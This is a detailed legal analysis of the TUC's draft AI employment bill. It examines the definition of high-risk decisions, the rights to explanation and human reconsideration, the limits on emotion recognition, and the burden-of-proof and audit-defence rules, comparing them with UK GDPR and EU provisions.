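# Individual rights and discrimination rules in the Trades Union Congress's draft AI employment bill

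## The draft bill and the decisions it covers

The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill is a draft law on how British employers may use AI in recruitment and at work. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, published it on 18 April 2024, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024). It is written as a parliamentary bill, with 52 clauses, four schedules, explanatory notes and worked examples. Parts of it deal with trade unions, regulators and the auditing of software. Other parts would give individuals the right to get an explanation of a decision, have a person reconsider it, be protected from some uses of emotion recognition, bring a discrimination claim on easier terms, and ignore work messages after hours. Most of these rights depend on the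 concept of a high-risk decision, which is roughly a decision about someone's working life that an AI system made or helped an employer make, and that could have serious consequences for that person.

### Who wrote it and why

Two barristers, Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters of the AI Law Consultancy at Cloisters Chambers, drafted the bill for a taskforce that the TUC set up in September 2023 with the Minderoo Centre at the University of Cambridge. In its background paper, the TUC (2024) also credits an earlier bill by Mick Whitley, then Labour MP for Birkenhead, who based it on a TUC manifesto about AI. On 17 May 2023, Whitley asked the House of Commons for leave to introduce that bill (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers’ Rights)*, 2023).

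In the explanatory notes to *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, Allen and Masters (2024) justify the bill on the grounds that people often do not know the reasons for an AI-assisted decision and may have no chance to question it. They add that badly used systems make work less of a human relationship. An advisory committee met three times during the project. Its members came from unions, universities, several political parties, the technology trade body techUK and the CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff. Their membership does not show that they agreed with the policy, which Allen and Masters present as the TUC's own.

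British law already covered many of these decisions. The Equality Act 2010 bars employers from discriminating on grounds such as sex, race, disability and age, whether or not software is involved. The UK GDPR, the data protection law, governs what employers do with personal information. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026) summarises the safeguards in Article 22C of that law, which apply only to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. People facing such decisions must receive information about them and be able to make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Individuals take most employment disputes, including discrimination claims, to specialist employment tribunals, where each side ordinarily pays its own costs whatever the result. Allen and Masters chose these tribunals for the new rights too.

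### What makes a decision high-risk

Clauses 3, 5 and 6 set out the definition. Clause 3 uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's November 2023 wording to define an artificial intelligence system as a machine-based system that "infers from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A system can fall within the clause even if a human is involved. Under clause 5, an employer or its agent must make a decision in relation to employees, workers or jobseekers, and the AI system must have taken or supported it. A decision not to act counts, as does profiling, which includes using data to assess or predict such things as a person's reliability, state of health or interest in joining a union. Clause 6 also requires that the decision have the capacity or potential to produce legal effects for the person, or "other similarly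 significant effects".

That last phrase comes almost unchanged from the UK GDPR, but the word "supported" is a sharp departure from it. In one of the notes' examples, a large bank uses AI to rank its staff, and an employee with authority to move people up or down the list then decides the bonuses. Article 22C would probably not cover the bonus decision, because a person with real power over the result made it, but the bill would.

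The draft bill does not specify how much AI support brings a decision within its scope, and no clause requires that support to have affected the outcome. If a manager has a chatbot summarise six months of appraisal notes before deciding whether to dismiss someone, the chatbot has supported the decision, even if the summary contained nothing new to her. Using it only to tidy the dismissal letter after she had made up her mind would not be support in any ordinary sense. On a plain reading, then, the use of a good deal of everyday office software would bring a decision within the bill.

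Clause 6 treats legal effects as effects on a person's rights and responsibilities under the common law, contract, tort (delict in Scotland) and the legislation listed in Schedule 1. That legislation includes the Employment Rights Act 1996, the Working Time Regulations, the National Minimum Wage Act and the UK GDPR. Almost any decision about a person's job could affect at least one of these rights or responsibilities.

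Schedule 2 lists activities that count as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise. They include recruitment, pay and other terms, benefits, working hours, capability assessments, discipline, job evaluation, references and the termination of employment. The list also covers assessments of a person's performance, behaviour, location and much else, and it ends with "other acts or omissions consequential to employment", which is wide enough to include most other employment decisions. To rebut the presumption, an employer would have to show that the decision could not have produced a legal or similarly significant effect, not just that it produced none in that case. An AI tool that predicts which staff would enjoy a quiz night would be presumed high-risk because it deals with "personal preferences", though the employer should be able to rebut the presumption easily.

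Clause 6 allows the Secretary of State to make regulations on the factors an employer may rely on. The notes suggest two such factors, which are that the decision is routine and under significant direct human control, or that it follows a process agreed with a recognised trade union. Broad regulations on human control could remove much of the coverage that the word "supported" adds to the bill.

Clause 10 defines three groups of protected people: employees, workers and jobseekers. Employees have a contract of employment. Workers include employees and others who personally perform work for someone who is not their client or customer, which excludes people in business on their own account. Allen and Masters took both definitions from the Employment Rights Act 1996. They added the jobseeker, a person "actively seeking new employment", whether or not already in a job. The term is broader than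 the Equality Act's job applicant because recruitment software may pass someone over before there is a job to apply for. However, it is unclear exactly who counts as a jobseeker. The notes describe people who keep themselves in the jobs market online, some of whom deal with prospective employers without directly knowing it. But a nurse who left a profile on a recruitment site five years ago and has forgotten about it is hard to describe as actively seeking new employment.

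### The definition applied to cases

In one test case from the notes, a large supermarket chain uses AI to analyse footfall and the weather, then sets shift times and staffing levels from the results. Allen and Masters treat this as high-risk even though the system uses none of the employees' own data. The clauses support them, since the test in clause 5 is whether the decision relates to workers, whatever the data relates to, and Schedule 2 lists working hours. However, in a House of Lords debate on 5 June 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill* (2025), one speaker put rota planning among "low-risk use cases", together with document handling and payroll automation, and warned against burdensome rules for well-intentioned employers. The low-risk label may be fair for a rota that moves people between similar shifts, but it is less so for a parent whose hours move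 from mornings to evenings. A presumption of high risk that the employer can rebut allows for both cases.

If a bottle factory uses AI to decide how many bottles to make each month, with no effect on anyone's shifts, the bill would not apply because no decision about workers is involved. But if the production manager cancels the Friday night shift because of the forecast, an AI system has supported a decision about working hours, and the bill would apply to the cancellation, though not to the forecast.

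Clause 5 excludes benefits and services of the same description as those the employer offers to the public, a rule modelled on the Equality Act. If an employee of a company that lends to the public applies for one of its loans as an ordinary customer and an AI system refuses, the bill does not cover that decision. It would cover a decision about a cheap loan open only to staff, because Schedule 2 lists access to benefits associated with employment.

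The notes also exclude any process that is "simply automated, routine, low impact", such as filtering data in an Excel spreadsheet, but no clause contains an exception in those words. When a recruiter filters out every applicant without a degree, the process is automated and routine, but it has a considerable impact on those applicants, and recruitment is on the Schedule 2 list. The filter falls outside the bill under clause 3 because the spreadsheet applies a condition that a person typed in and does not infer anything.

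That reasoning may exclude a case the drafters wanted to include, an employer's absence-management system that monitors attendance and triggers each stage of a formal procedure. In the fuller version of the example, a long-standing employee with stress-related absences receives a final written warning because the system did not correctly process her doctor's fit note. The notes treat the warning as a high-risk decision. Yet such a system may need only a fixed rule, such as starting stage one after three absences in six months, and that rule infers no more than the spreadsheet does.

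The rest of the bill does not clearly cover the example. Clause 3 lists functions of AI systems, including "classification" and "organisation", but it describes systems that already meet the definition and does not relax the requirement to infer. The presumption in Schedule 2 applies only once an AI system has taken or supported the decision. A tribunal might look to the notes for the drafters' intention, although the notes include a warning that they are not part of the Act. If the software read fit notes by image recognition, or predicted who would be absent next, it would easily satisfy clause 3. Two employees with identical warnings could therefore have different rights because of differences in how the software works, which neither employee has seen.

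The drafters partly created this gap themselves. They borrowed the UK GDPR's definition of profiling but replaced the word "automated" with a reference to artificial intelligence. If they had based the whole definition on automated processing, it would have covered the absence system and the degree filter with little argument. The government's 2026 paper on workplace monitoring also treats rules-based systems as distinct from AI, which would not help an employee arguing for a broad reading.

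### The further condition of detriment

A high-risk decision obliges an employer to assess the risks and consult its staff. An individual can demand an explanation under clause 17, demand human reconsideration under clause 18, or invoke the limit on emotion recognition in clause 21 only if the decision also is, or might reasonably be expected to be, to their detriment. The bill does not define "detriment".

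If the supermarket's system moves two people from Saturday to Tuesday, the decision is high-risk for both. But only someone who has suffered a detriment may ask for an explanation. That includes the person who loses a weekend pay premium but not the one who wanted Saturdays free.

The drafters seem to have intended a low threshold. In another of their examples, a call-centre employee who believes that the software always sends her the difficult clients has a right to an explanation, although the example does not suggest that she has lost pay. She may be mistaken, but the right would be of little use if she had to prove the disadvantage before she could find out. The words "might reasonably be expected" ease this difficulty, since she would need only a reasonable basis for thinking that the allocation disadvantages her.

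It is harder to say whether possible future harm counts as a detriment. For example, a system might score employees out of ten and give one employee a seven when most colleagues get an eight. The score has no immediate effect, but a manager may use it later when deciding whom to make redundant. A tribunal would probably give "detriment" the meaning it has in other employment and discrimination statutes, although the bill does not require this.

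### Where the proposal stands

The published text is headed "As introduced", but the space for a sponsor reads "Presented by xxx". There is no sign that any MP or peer has introduced it, and even if Parliament passed it, most of it would not take effect for two years. Two bills with similar names are separate from the TUC's. Whitley's came earlier, in the 2022–23 session, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights) Bill* (2023). Lord Holmes's general AI regulation bill had its first reading on 4 March 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025).

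The law firm Linklaters judged in *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like* that the TUC's draft "could prove influential". Related ideas reached the House of Lords in 2025, when Lord Clement-Jones and Lord Knight of Weymouth tabled amendments to the Employment Rights Bill to define an AI system and require workplace AI risk assessments. The UK Parliament published the amendments, and the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body, has reproduced them with the opening speech. On 21 July 2025 Lord Clement-Jones cited the TUC's bill by name, including its right to human review, according to Parallel Parliament. The government's 2026 account of employers' existing duties mentions data protection impact assessments but no workplace AI risk assessment of the kind the amendments proposed.

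The UK government later consulted on a related subject, workplace monitoring technologies, from 8 July to 30 September 2026. It defines these as digital tools that gather or analyse information about workers, or help employers to make decisions with it. The definition includes rules-based tools such as the absence system. The consultation focuses on people already at work, whereas the TUC's bill also protects jobseekers.

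The consultation paper sets out three options:

- Option A is a statutory code of practice with supporting guidance. Tribunals could adjust compensation by up to 25 per cent where an employer had unreasonably failed to follow the code, but only in a claim that the worker had won under existing law.
- Option B is a legal duty to consult and negotiate with trade unions or elected representatives, with a view to agreement. The employer could still go ahead without agreement.
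- Option C is guidance without statutory force.

The government stated no settled preference and did not rule out doing nothing. Its main concern is how employers inform and consult their workforce. None of the options would give an individual a new right to an explanation or to human reconsideration, or change who must prove discrimination. The closest is a good-practice principle that workers should have a clear way to request a review or appeal. If included in a statutory code, the principle could strengthen an existing claim, such as one for unfair dismissal, but workers could not bring a claim based on it alone. The paper concedes that this would do less for workers who are not employees, because they have fewer claims it could support.

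The TUC responded on 28 September 2026. In *Make Work Pay*, Adam Cantwell-Corn and Isabella Rhodes welcome the consultation and recall Labour's promise to require consultation and negotiation on proposals for surveillance technologies, which is essentially option B. They argue that employers introduce monitoring without consulting or negotiating, and cite a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect in which more than 70 per cent of respondents had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions on technology. The survey covers only one union's members and is six years old, so it supports the complaint but does not show how common the problem is in 2026.

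The government has promised to publish a response after analysing the replies. It appears not to have done so by 3 December 2026, when *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) still described the matter as under consideration.

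## Explanations, human reconsideration and emotion recognition

Clause 17 of the draft bill would let a worker who has lost out through a high-risk decision ask the employer to explain it, and clause 18 would let the worker ask for a trained person to reconsider it. Clause 21 would prohibit some decisions involving emotion recognition technology.

### The right to an explanation

Clause 17 would require the employer to explain a high-risk decision in writing, free of charge and in terms that are easy to understand, and to address how it affects the person who asked. That person must send a written request within three months of becoming aware of the decision, and the employer then has 28 days to reply. The two sides can agree on a longer period, and a tribunal could accept a late request or reply where that is "just and equitable". Requests go to a contact the employer has nominated as competent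 to explain. If there is none, they go to the most senior person in the organisation, which ought to encourage employers to nominate someone.

The employer has four grounds for refusing:

- It is not reasonably practicable to provide an explanation.
- The employer has already personally reconsidered the decision.
- The request duplicates one that the employer has properly reconsidered in the past three months.
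- The request is vexatious or excessive, which the employer has to prove.

The call-centre employee in Allen and Masters believes that the software always sends her the difficult clients. If the bill were in force and she learned on 4 May that an AI system matches staff with callers, she would have until 4 August to ask for an explanation. If she wrote on 1 June, the employer would have to reply by 29 June.

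A worker may have noticed in January that she was getting difficult calls and assumed that a supervisor was assigning them. This should not start the three-month period, which runs from when she became aware of a high-risk decision. A decision is high-risk only if an AI system took or supported it. Clause 16 would require employers to keep a register of such systems that staff can read, but the period depends on what she knew, even if she could have learned more from the register.

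What the reply must contain is less clear. The clause expressly requires only that it address how the decision "affects" her, and an employer could satisfy that wording by writing that the software routes calls to her and that her calls therefore last longer than average. However, an explanation of a decision ordinarily includes the reasons for it, and Allen and Masters assume in their example that she would learn how the system allocates her work. The Secretary of State could settle this with regulations on the contents of an explanation.

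The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a similar question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

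By that standard, the call-centre employee might learn that she gets complaint calls because she resolved 80 per cent of them last year, against a team average of 60 per cent, and that she would have received half as many if her record had been average. She could check those figures and dispute them. British courts may take CJEU rulings made after 2020 into account but need not follow them, and this one interprets data protection law. The ruling would still be a sensible model for regulations under clause 17.

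The judgment also covers trade secrets, for which clause 17 has no rule. The call centre bought its software from another company, which may not want to reveal how the software works. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an organisation that relies on a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Under the bill, the employer would more likely reply that an explanation was not reasonably practicable, and nobody independent would examine that reply unless she complained to a tribunal.

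### What human reconsideration adds

A person has six months to request human reconsideration, again counted from when they became aware of the decision. The call-centre employee would therefore have until 4 November. The employer must complete the reconsideration and notify the person of the outcome in writing within 28 days, presumably counted from the request, although clause 18 does not specify this. If the call-centre employee received her explanation on 29 June and asked for reconsideration on 6 July, she should have the outcome by 3 August.

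The bill calls the reviewer a "competent agent". This person must be suitably trained, designated by the employer for the task, and able to discuss and clarify the facts and reasons behind the decision and to alter it. The clause does not prevent an employer from designating the manager who made the original decision. The agent must be able to discuss the reasons, but has no express duty to do so with the person affected or to include them in the written outcome.

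The case of the unprocessed fit note shows why an explanation may not be enough. (The example applies only if the absence system counts as AI, which is doubtful.) The employee might learn that the system had recorded her absence as unauthorised, but the final written warning would remain on her file. Under clause 18, a person with power to withdraw the warning would have to look at the case again, and could read the note.

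In another of the notes' examples, a warehouse system times each task and the employer imposes a sanction on a slow worker. The employer would break clause 18 if the worker had no way to tell a human why he was late, for example because a pallet had blocked the aisle. The system may have applied its target time correctly, so an explanation of the decision would reveal no mistake, but a manager could still decide that the sanction was unfair.

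### Two exceptions that undermine these rights

The order of the requests matters because clause 17(5)(b) removes the right to an explanation once the employer has personally reconsidered the decision. Suppose the call-centre employee asks for reconsideration first, on 1 June. On 29 June she receives a letter saying that a manager has looked at her allocation and will not change it. If she then asks for an explanation on 6 July, the employer can refuse, even though she is within her three months. If she had asked for the explanation first, she would have been entitled to both the explanation and the reconsideration.

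She could send both requests on the same day, but the employer might finish the reconsideration first and then claim that the exception applied. The better reading is that "already" refers to the date she asked for an explanation, though the clause is ambiguous. The exception also doesn't require her to have asked for the reconsideration. An employer that had a second manager glance at every AI-assisted decision could therefore argue that it never owed anyone an explanation. A tribunal would probably reject that argument by reading "personally reconsidered" to mean a proper reconsideration under clause 18.

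Clause 18(8)(a) creates the opposite problem by excusing the employer from reconsidering a decision if it is not reasonably practicable to *explain* it. An opaque system could therefore defeat both rights, even though a person can often reconsider a decision without knowing how the software reached it. A recruiter can still read a job application that a system rejected for reasons nobody can reconstruct, and the manager in the warehouse can still listen to the story about the pallet. Human reconsideration would be most useful in these cases, since the person cannot get an explanation.

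The notes' only example of an impracticable explanation involves an AI tool that analysed data on more than a million users before choosing whom to show a job advertisement. The difficulty in that example is the size of the task as much as the opacity of the software. The text does not rule out the same excuse for an employer that chose a system it could not explain, although a tribunal might reject it, and under clause 19 the employer would have to show that it had complied. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, by contrast, the CJEU held that the complexity of the operations could not relieve an organisation of its duty to explain.

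Both faults look like drafting slips, as if the drafters had copied phrases between the clauses. The exceptions to the right to an explanation refer to reconsideration, while the first exception to the right to reconsideration refers to an explanation. Replacing "reconsidered" with "explained" in clause 17(5), and "provide an explanation" with "reconsider the decision" in clause 18(8)(a), would fix most of the problem.

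### Existing rights under the UK GDPR

New UK rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). Previously, people had a general right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects. The new rules, in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), allow most such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards.

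Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22B is stricter about sensitive data, such as health information. An organisation can base a solely automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract or the law requires the decision and there is a substantial public interest. Article 22C sets out the safeguards described earlier, including human intervention. Article 22D allows the Secretary of State to define by regulations what counts as meaningful human involvement.

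The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which covers automated decision-making (ADM), human involvement is meaningful if a trained person with authority to change the result reviews each decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough. In one example, a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The safeguards do not apply because the manager's involvement is meaningful.

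The ICO also considers that a system that only applies a simple rule written by a person is not making a decision of its own. An absence system that issued a warning after every third absence might therefore fall outside Article 22C as well as the TUC's bill.

When a decision falls within Article 22C, existing law in some ways protects people more than the bill would. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) sets out what organisations should do in practice, and the table uses it for points the articles don't cover.

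| | Clauses 17 and 18 of the bill | Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Covers decisions that AI took or merely supported | Covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement |
| Detriment | Actual or reasonably expected | Not required |
| Information about the decision | On written request | Without a request |
| Time limit for the person | Three months for an explanation, six for reconsideration | None in these articles |
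| Employer's time to act on a request | 28 days | One month, or up to three if the request is complex |
| Exception where an explanation is impracticable | Yes, for both rights | None in these articles |

The ICO's draft guidance also recommends giving the reviewer all the relevant data and requiring them to consider any new evidence from the person affected. Clause 18 contains neither requirement.

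The bill's main advantage is that it covers decisions that AI only supported. How much difference this would make depends on how often managers really exercise judgment, and the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* suggests that many do not. It draws on evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated ones. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding does not show how common the practice is across the economy.

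A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, describes a manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. She reads the green applications carefully but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated, although a human clicked the button. Two applicants for the same job can therefore have different rights, depending on how long the manager spent on each application.

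Under the UK GDPR, a rejected applicant has a right to human intervention if the manager only glanced at her application, but not if the manager read it properly. She is unlikely to know which happened. The bill would give her a right to human reconsideration in either case, because the software supported the rejection. It would mostly make an existing right easier to use where the manager had rubber-stamped the decision, and would create a new right where the manager had properly considered it.

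The guidance may still change. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to the government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the Commission still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). A statutory code on AI and automated decisions is also due. The regulator's call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November, will inform that code, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

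### Whether human reviewers correct AI systems

Clause 18 is useful only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the software. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI system whose racial bias the researchers controlled. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90 per cent of cases. Some followed biased recommendations that they considered poor or unimportant.

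Evidence from a working recruitment platform is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares recruiters searching a database of CVs by hand, AI matching candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer results. But a recruiter searching a database is not reviewing a decision the software has already made, so the study does not show that people would correct a faulty decision.

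Neither study reproduces the situation in clause 18. A competent agent would have a single disputed case, a complaint from the person affected and up to 28 days, whereas participants in the experiment had no complaint to consider. The agent should therefore be less likely to defer to the system, but one who starts with its score may still look for reasons to support it. The Secretary of State could use the power in clause 18(11) to regulate the form of a reconsideration, for example by requiring the agent to reach a provisional view from the original evidence before seeing the score.

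Clause 14 of the bill would require an employer's annual risk assessment to record how often human reconsideration had changed decisions. If an employer reconsidered 400 decisions in a year and changed none, its system might be very accurate, but a few of the cases would be worth checking.

### The limit on emotion recognition

Clause 9 defines emotion recognition technology as an AI system used to identify or infer people's "attention, emotions, or intentions" from their biometric data. Clause 21 prohibits using it in a high-risk decision only if the decision causes the person a detriment or could reasonably be expected to cause one. An employer could still buy and run the software, and use it for decisions that harm nobody. The prohibition is therefore narrower than the "outright ban" that the law firm CMS describes in *Is the UK's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation sustainable?*

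Allen and Masters justify the prohibition on the grounds that the technology is highly intrusive and that there are concerns about its accuracy. The concerns about accuracy are well supported. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions of anger vary greatly between people and situations, and that the same expression can accompany different emotions. The review is older than today's AI systems, which may measure faces much better, but better measurement does not remove the ambiguity if an angry person and a person concentrating hard make the same face.

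One example in the notes is a tool that uses expression and body language to assess whether someone is likely to be committing fraud. Clause 21 would prohibit an employer from suspending a cashier because of the tool's result, even if the cashier had committed fraud. Merely opening an investigation because of the result would probably break the clause too, since steps in disciplinary matters are presumed high-risk and most people would reasonably regard an investigation as a disadvantage. The bill would not cover use of the tool on shoppers.

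The other example is a tool that checks whether employees are paying attention to online training. An employer could use it to find which part of a course bores employees and rewrite that part. The employer could not use the results to fail someone on the course or lower her appraisal score. It is unclear whether making her watch ten minutes again would be a detriment, because the inconvenience is so small.

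The European Union has a broader rule. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not require a detrimental decision, so an employer could break it just by using the software. But the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers emotions and intentions, not attention, so the ban would more clearly cover a training tool that inferred boredom than one that recorded only whether employees were looking at the screen.

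Clause 21 is stricter in one respect, because it has no exception for safety. A camera in a lorry cab might infer from the driver's eyes that his attention is failing. An alarm to rouse him would cause no obvious detriment. But if the employer took him off the road and he lost the rest of the shift's pay, the decision would appear unlawful, even if it was sensible. The EU's safety exception would be available for such a system, if the EU's ban applied to it at all. The TUC's bill would be better with a similar exception, perhaps on condition that the driver keeps his pay.

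Another difficulty is that clause 7(3) requires biometric data to "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. A supplier might argue that its software discards the image of the face and keeps only measurements of the eyebrows and mouth, which could belong to thousands of people. The notes treat both of their examples as emotion recognition without addressing this point. The EU's AI Act omits the unique identification requirement from its definition of biometric data, and the TUC's bill could do the same.

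A tool that analysed only the words in employees' emails for signs of anger or disloyalty would normally fall outside clause 21, because the content of a message is not biometric data. The European Commission interprets the EU ban the same way in its guidelines. If the tool also measured typing rhythm, which is a behavioural characteristic and can identify a person, the clause might apply. Even if clause 21 did not apply, an employee who missed a promotion because software rated her emails as hostile could still ask for an explanation and for human reconsideration, since an AI system would have supported a high-risk decision to her detriment.

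## Discrimination claims, the burden of proof and the audit defence

A worker who believes that software treated her worse because of her sex or race may want compensation as well as an explanation. To get compensation, she needs to bring a discrimination claim under the Equality Act 2010. Part 5 of the bill (clauses 24 to 30) would amend that Act so that, in claims concerning AI, the employer would have to disprove discrimination from the outset. But it would also create a defence for an employer that had bought the system from someone else and audited it.

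### The present rule

An employer discriminates directly if it treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, for example by marking down applications from women. It discriminates indirectly if it applies the same practice to everyone, the practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, and the employer cannot justify it. For example, an employer might discriminate indirectly against women by using a ranking tool that penalises career breaks.

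Section 136 of the Equality Act divides the burden of proof into two stages. The claimant must first prove facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination if there were no other explanation. The tribunal considers evidence from both sides at this stage but ignores the employer's explanation. If the claimant succeeds, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. Otherwise, the employer does not have to explain anything.

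The first stage can be hard to pass, as the UK Supreme Court's *Royal Mail Group Ltd (Respondent) v Efobi (Appellant)* (2021) shows. Mr Efobi, a postman born in Nigeria who had qualifications in computing, claimed race discrimination after applying unsuccessfully for more than 30 managerial or technical jobs at Royal Mail in just over three years. Royal Mail called two managers as witnesses who knew how its recruitment worked in general, but none of the people who had rejected him. He argued that the tribunal should infer from their absence that they knew his race and had chosen people of other races. The court held that the tribunal was free not to draw those inferences, and that they would not have been enough to shift the burden to Royal Mail anyway.

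### What subsection (3A) would change

Clause 29 would add subsection (3A) to section 136, covering claims that an employer discriminated at work as a result of relying on an AI system. The tribunal would have to find that discrimination occurred unless the employer proved that neither the software nor the people who used it had caused any.

If Royal Mail had ranked its applicants with AI and the bill had been in force, Mr Efobi could have gone straight to the second stage. Royal Mail would have had to prove that neither the ranking nor the recruiters had discriminated against him in any of the applications. Evidence from two managers about the usual process would hardly have been enough.

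It is less clear whether a claimant would have to prove that the employer used AI at all. Subsection (3A) applies where someone "is alleged to have contravened" the Act through reliance on an AI system, which suggests that an allegation is enough. Allen and Masters appear to read it that way. In one of their examples, the new burden applies because AI is "said to be the cause" of the discrimination, although a manager was really responsible.

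An employer could cite *Efobi* in reply. Parliament had changed the first stage from "where … the complainant proves facts" to "if there are facts", and Mr Efobi argued that claimants therefore no longer had to prove anything. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, because under the general law a tribunal can find a fact only if someone admits it or the evidence shows it is probably true. But subsection (3A) departs from the old rule much more clearly than that change of wording did, so a tribunal would probably accept the allegation.

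That would make the clause too generous. A rejected applicant could reverse the burden of proof just by guessing that the employer had used AI, even if a manager had read every application. It would be better to require reasonable grounds for the belief, such as an entry in the employer's register of AI systems or a rejection that arrived two minutes after the application.

### Who should bear the risk of not knowing

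The case for reversing the burden of proof is that claimants cannot inspect an opaque system and employers are better placed to get evidence about it, so the employer should lose if the evidence does not settle the matter. Allen and Masters write that claimants should not lose "simply because a system is opaque and difficult to understand".

The first premise is well supported. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI systems are opaque and that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. Even a claimant who knows about the system may be unable to afford an investigation. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, points out in its slides *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights* that a claim may need expensive technical experts, whose fees even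 a successful claimant would normally have to pay.

The second premise is strongest when the evidence consists of results. Suppose that 500 women and 500 men apply for jobs, and a ranking tool shortlists 30 of the women and 70 of the men. A rejected woman knows only her own result, but the employer has everyone's and can count them without understanding the software. The woman would not need to understand it either to claim indirect discrimination, because British courts do not require a claimant to prove why a practice disadvantages her group.

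The employer may know much less about how the system works. The law firm Irwin Mitchell warns in *Uber Eats compensates driver* that employers may not discover a system's biases until they start to use it, and that testing may not reveal all the problems. The Joint Committee also concluded that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. A dental practice with eight staff might know no more about its recruitment software than the applicants do. If so, it would probably be unable to prove that the software had not discriminated.

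However, proving a negative is easier than it sounds. Employers already have to do it at the second stage of the present rule, and only on the balance of probabilities. An employer that buys software can also test it without seeing inside it, for example by submitting the same CV under a man's name and a woman's. That test would miss subtler clues, such as membership of a women's football team, but the employer could vary those too. Human decision-makers' minds are also opaque, as Mr Efobi found, but nobody can rerun a manager's decision in this way. This is probably the best reason for treating AI differently.

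### The audit defence

Allen and Masters accept that a buyer may be unable to explain its software, and offer it a defence instead. Under new subsection (3B), an employer or its agent that could not disprove discrimination would still escape liability if it met three conditions:

- It did not create or modify the AI system.
- Before using the system for high-risk decisions, it carried out a discrimination audit covering every stage of the value chain, meaning the steps in the system's development.
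- It had procedural safeguards designed to remove the risk of discrimination after the audit, including monitored steps to stop staff using the system in a discriminatory way.

The bill does not define "modify". Clause 4 lists "application configuration" among the steps in a system's development, so a claimant could argue that a retailer modified its recruitment software by telling it to give more weight to weekend availability, even though this looks like ordinary use. The condition could also discourage repairs. An employer that fixed a bias revealed by an audit would risk losing the defence, so it would be safer to ask the supplier to make the same correction.

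The audit would be even harder, because a buyer can rarely examine the whole value chain, which runs from acquiring training data to testing the model and configuring the software. On a strict reading, the defence would be unavailable to the employers that need it most because they cannot see how the system was built.

Clause 40 may soften this. In judging the audit, a tribunal would have to consider how far the employer had followed statutory guidance from the EHRC, whether the system met technical standards, and whether an approved body had certified it. A certificate would not be conclusive, but it might make up for the employer's inability to inspect the training data. In judging the safeguards, the tribunal would consider EHRC guidance and the employer's workplace AI risk assessments.

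Subsection (3B) does not expressly require the system to pass its audit. An employer that found a serious bias and kept using the system anyway should still fail to establish the defence, because its safeguards would hardly be designed to remove the risk.

Under clause 40(3), an employer loses the defence if it uses a system for a purpose it did not envisage when it acquired the system. If a bank bought a tool to suggest training courses and later used it to choose people for redundancy, the original audit would be of little value. But the bank would lose the defence even if it had audited the tool again for redundancies. This is particularly awkward for general-purpose AI systems, which employers buy partly because they expect to find new uses for them. It would be better to require a fresh audit for each new use.

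### The defence applied to three cases

In one of the notes' examples, an employer buys a system that assigns people to project teams without human review. The employer audits the system first and assesses its effect on different groups every year. A woman complains that the system often puts her on inferior projects because of her sex. The employer cannot explain why she gets them, but her claim fails because the audit defence succeeds.

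The notes do not include the findings of the annual assessments. If the assessments showed that women kept getting the inferior projects and the employer did nothing, its safeguards would look inadequate. The result would be easier to accept if there was no such pattern.

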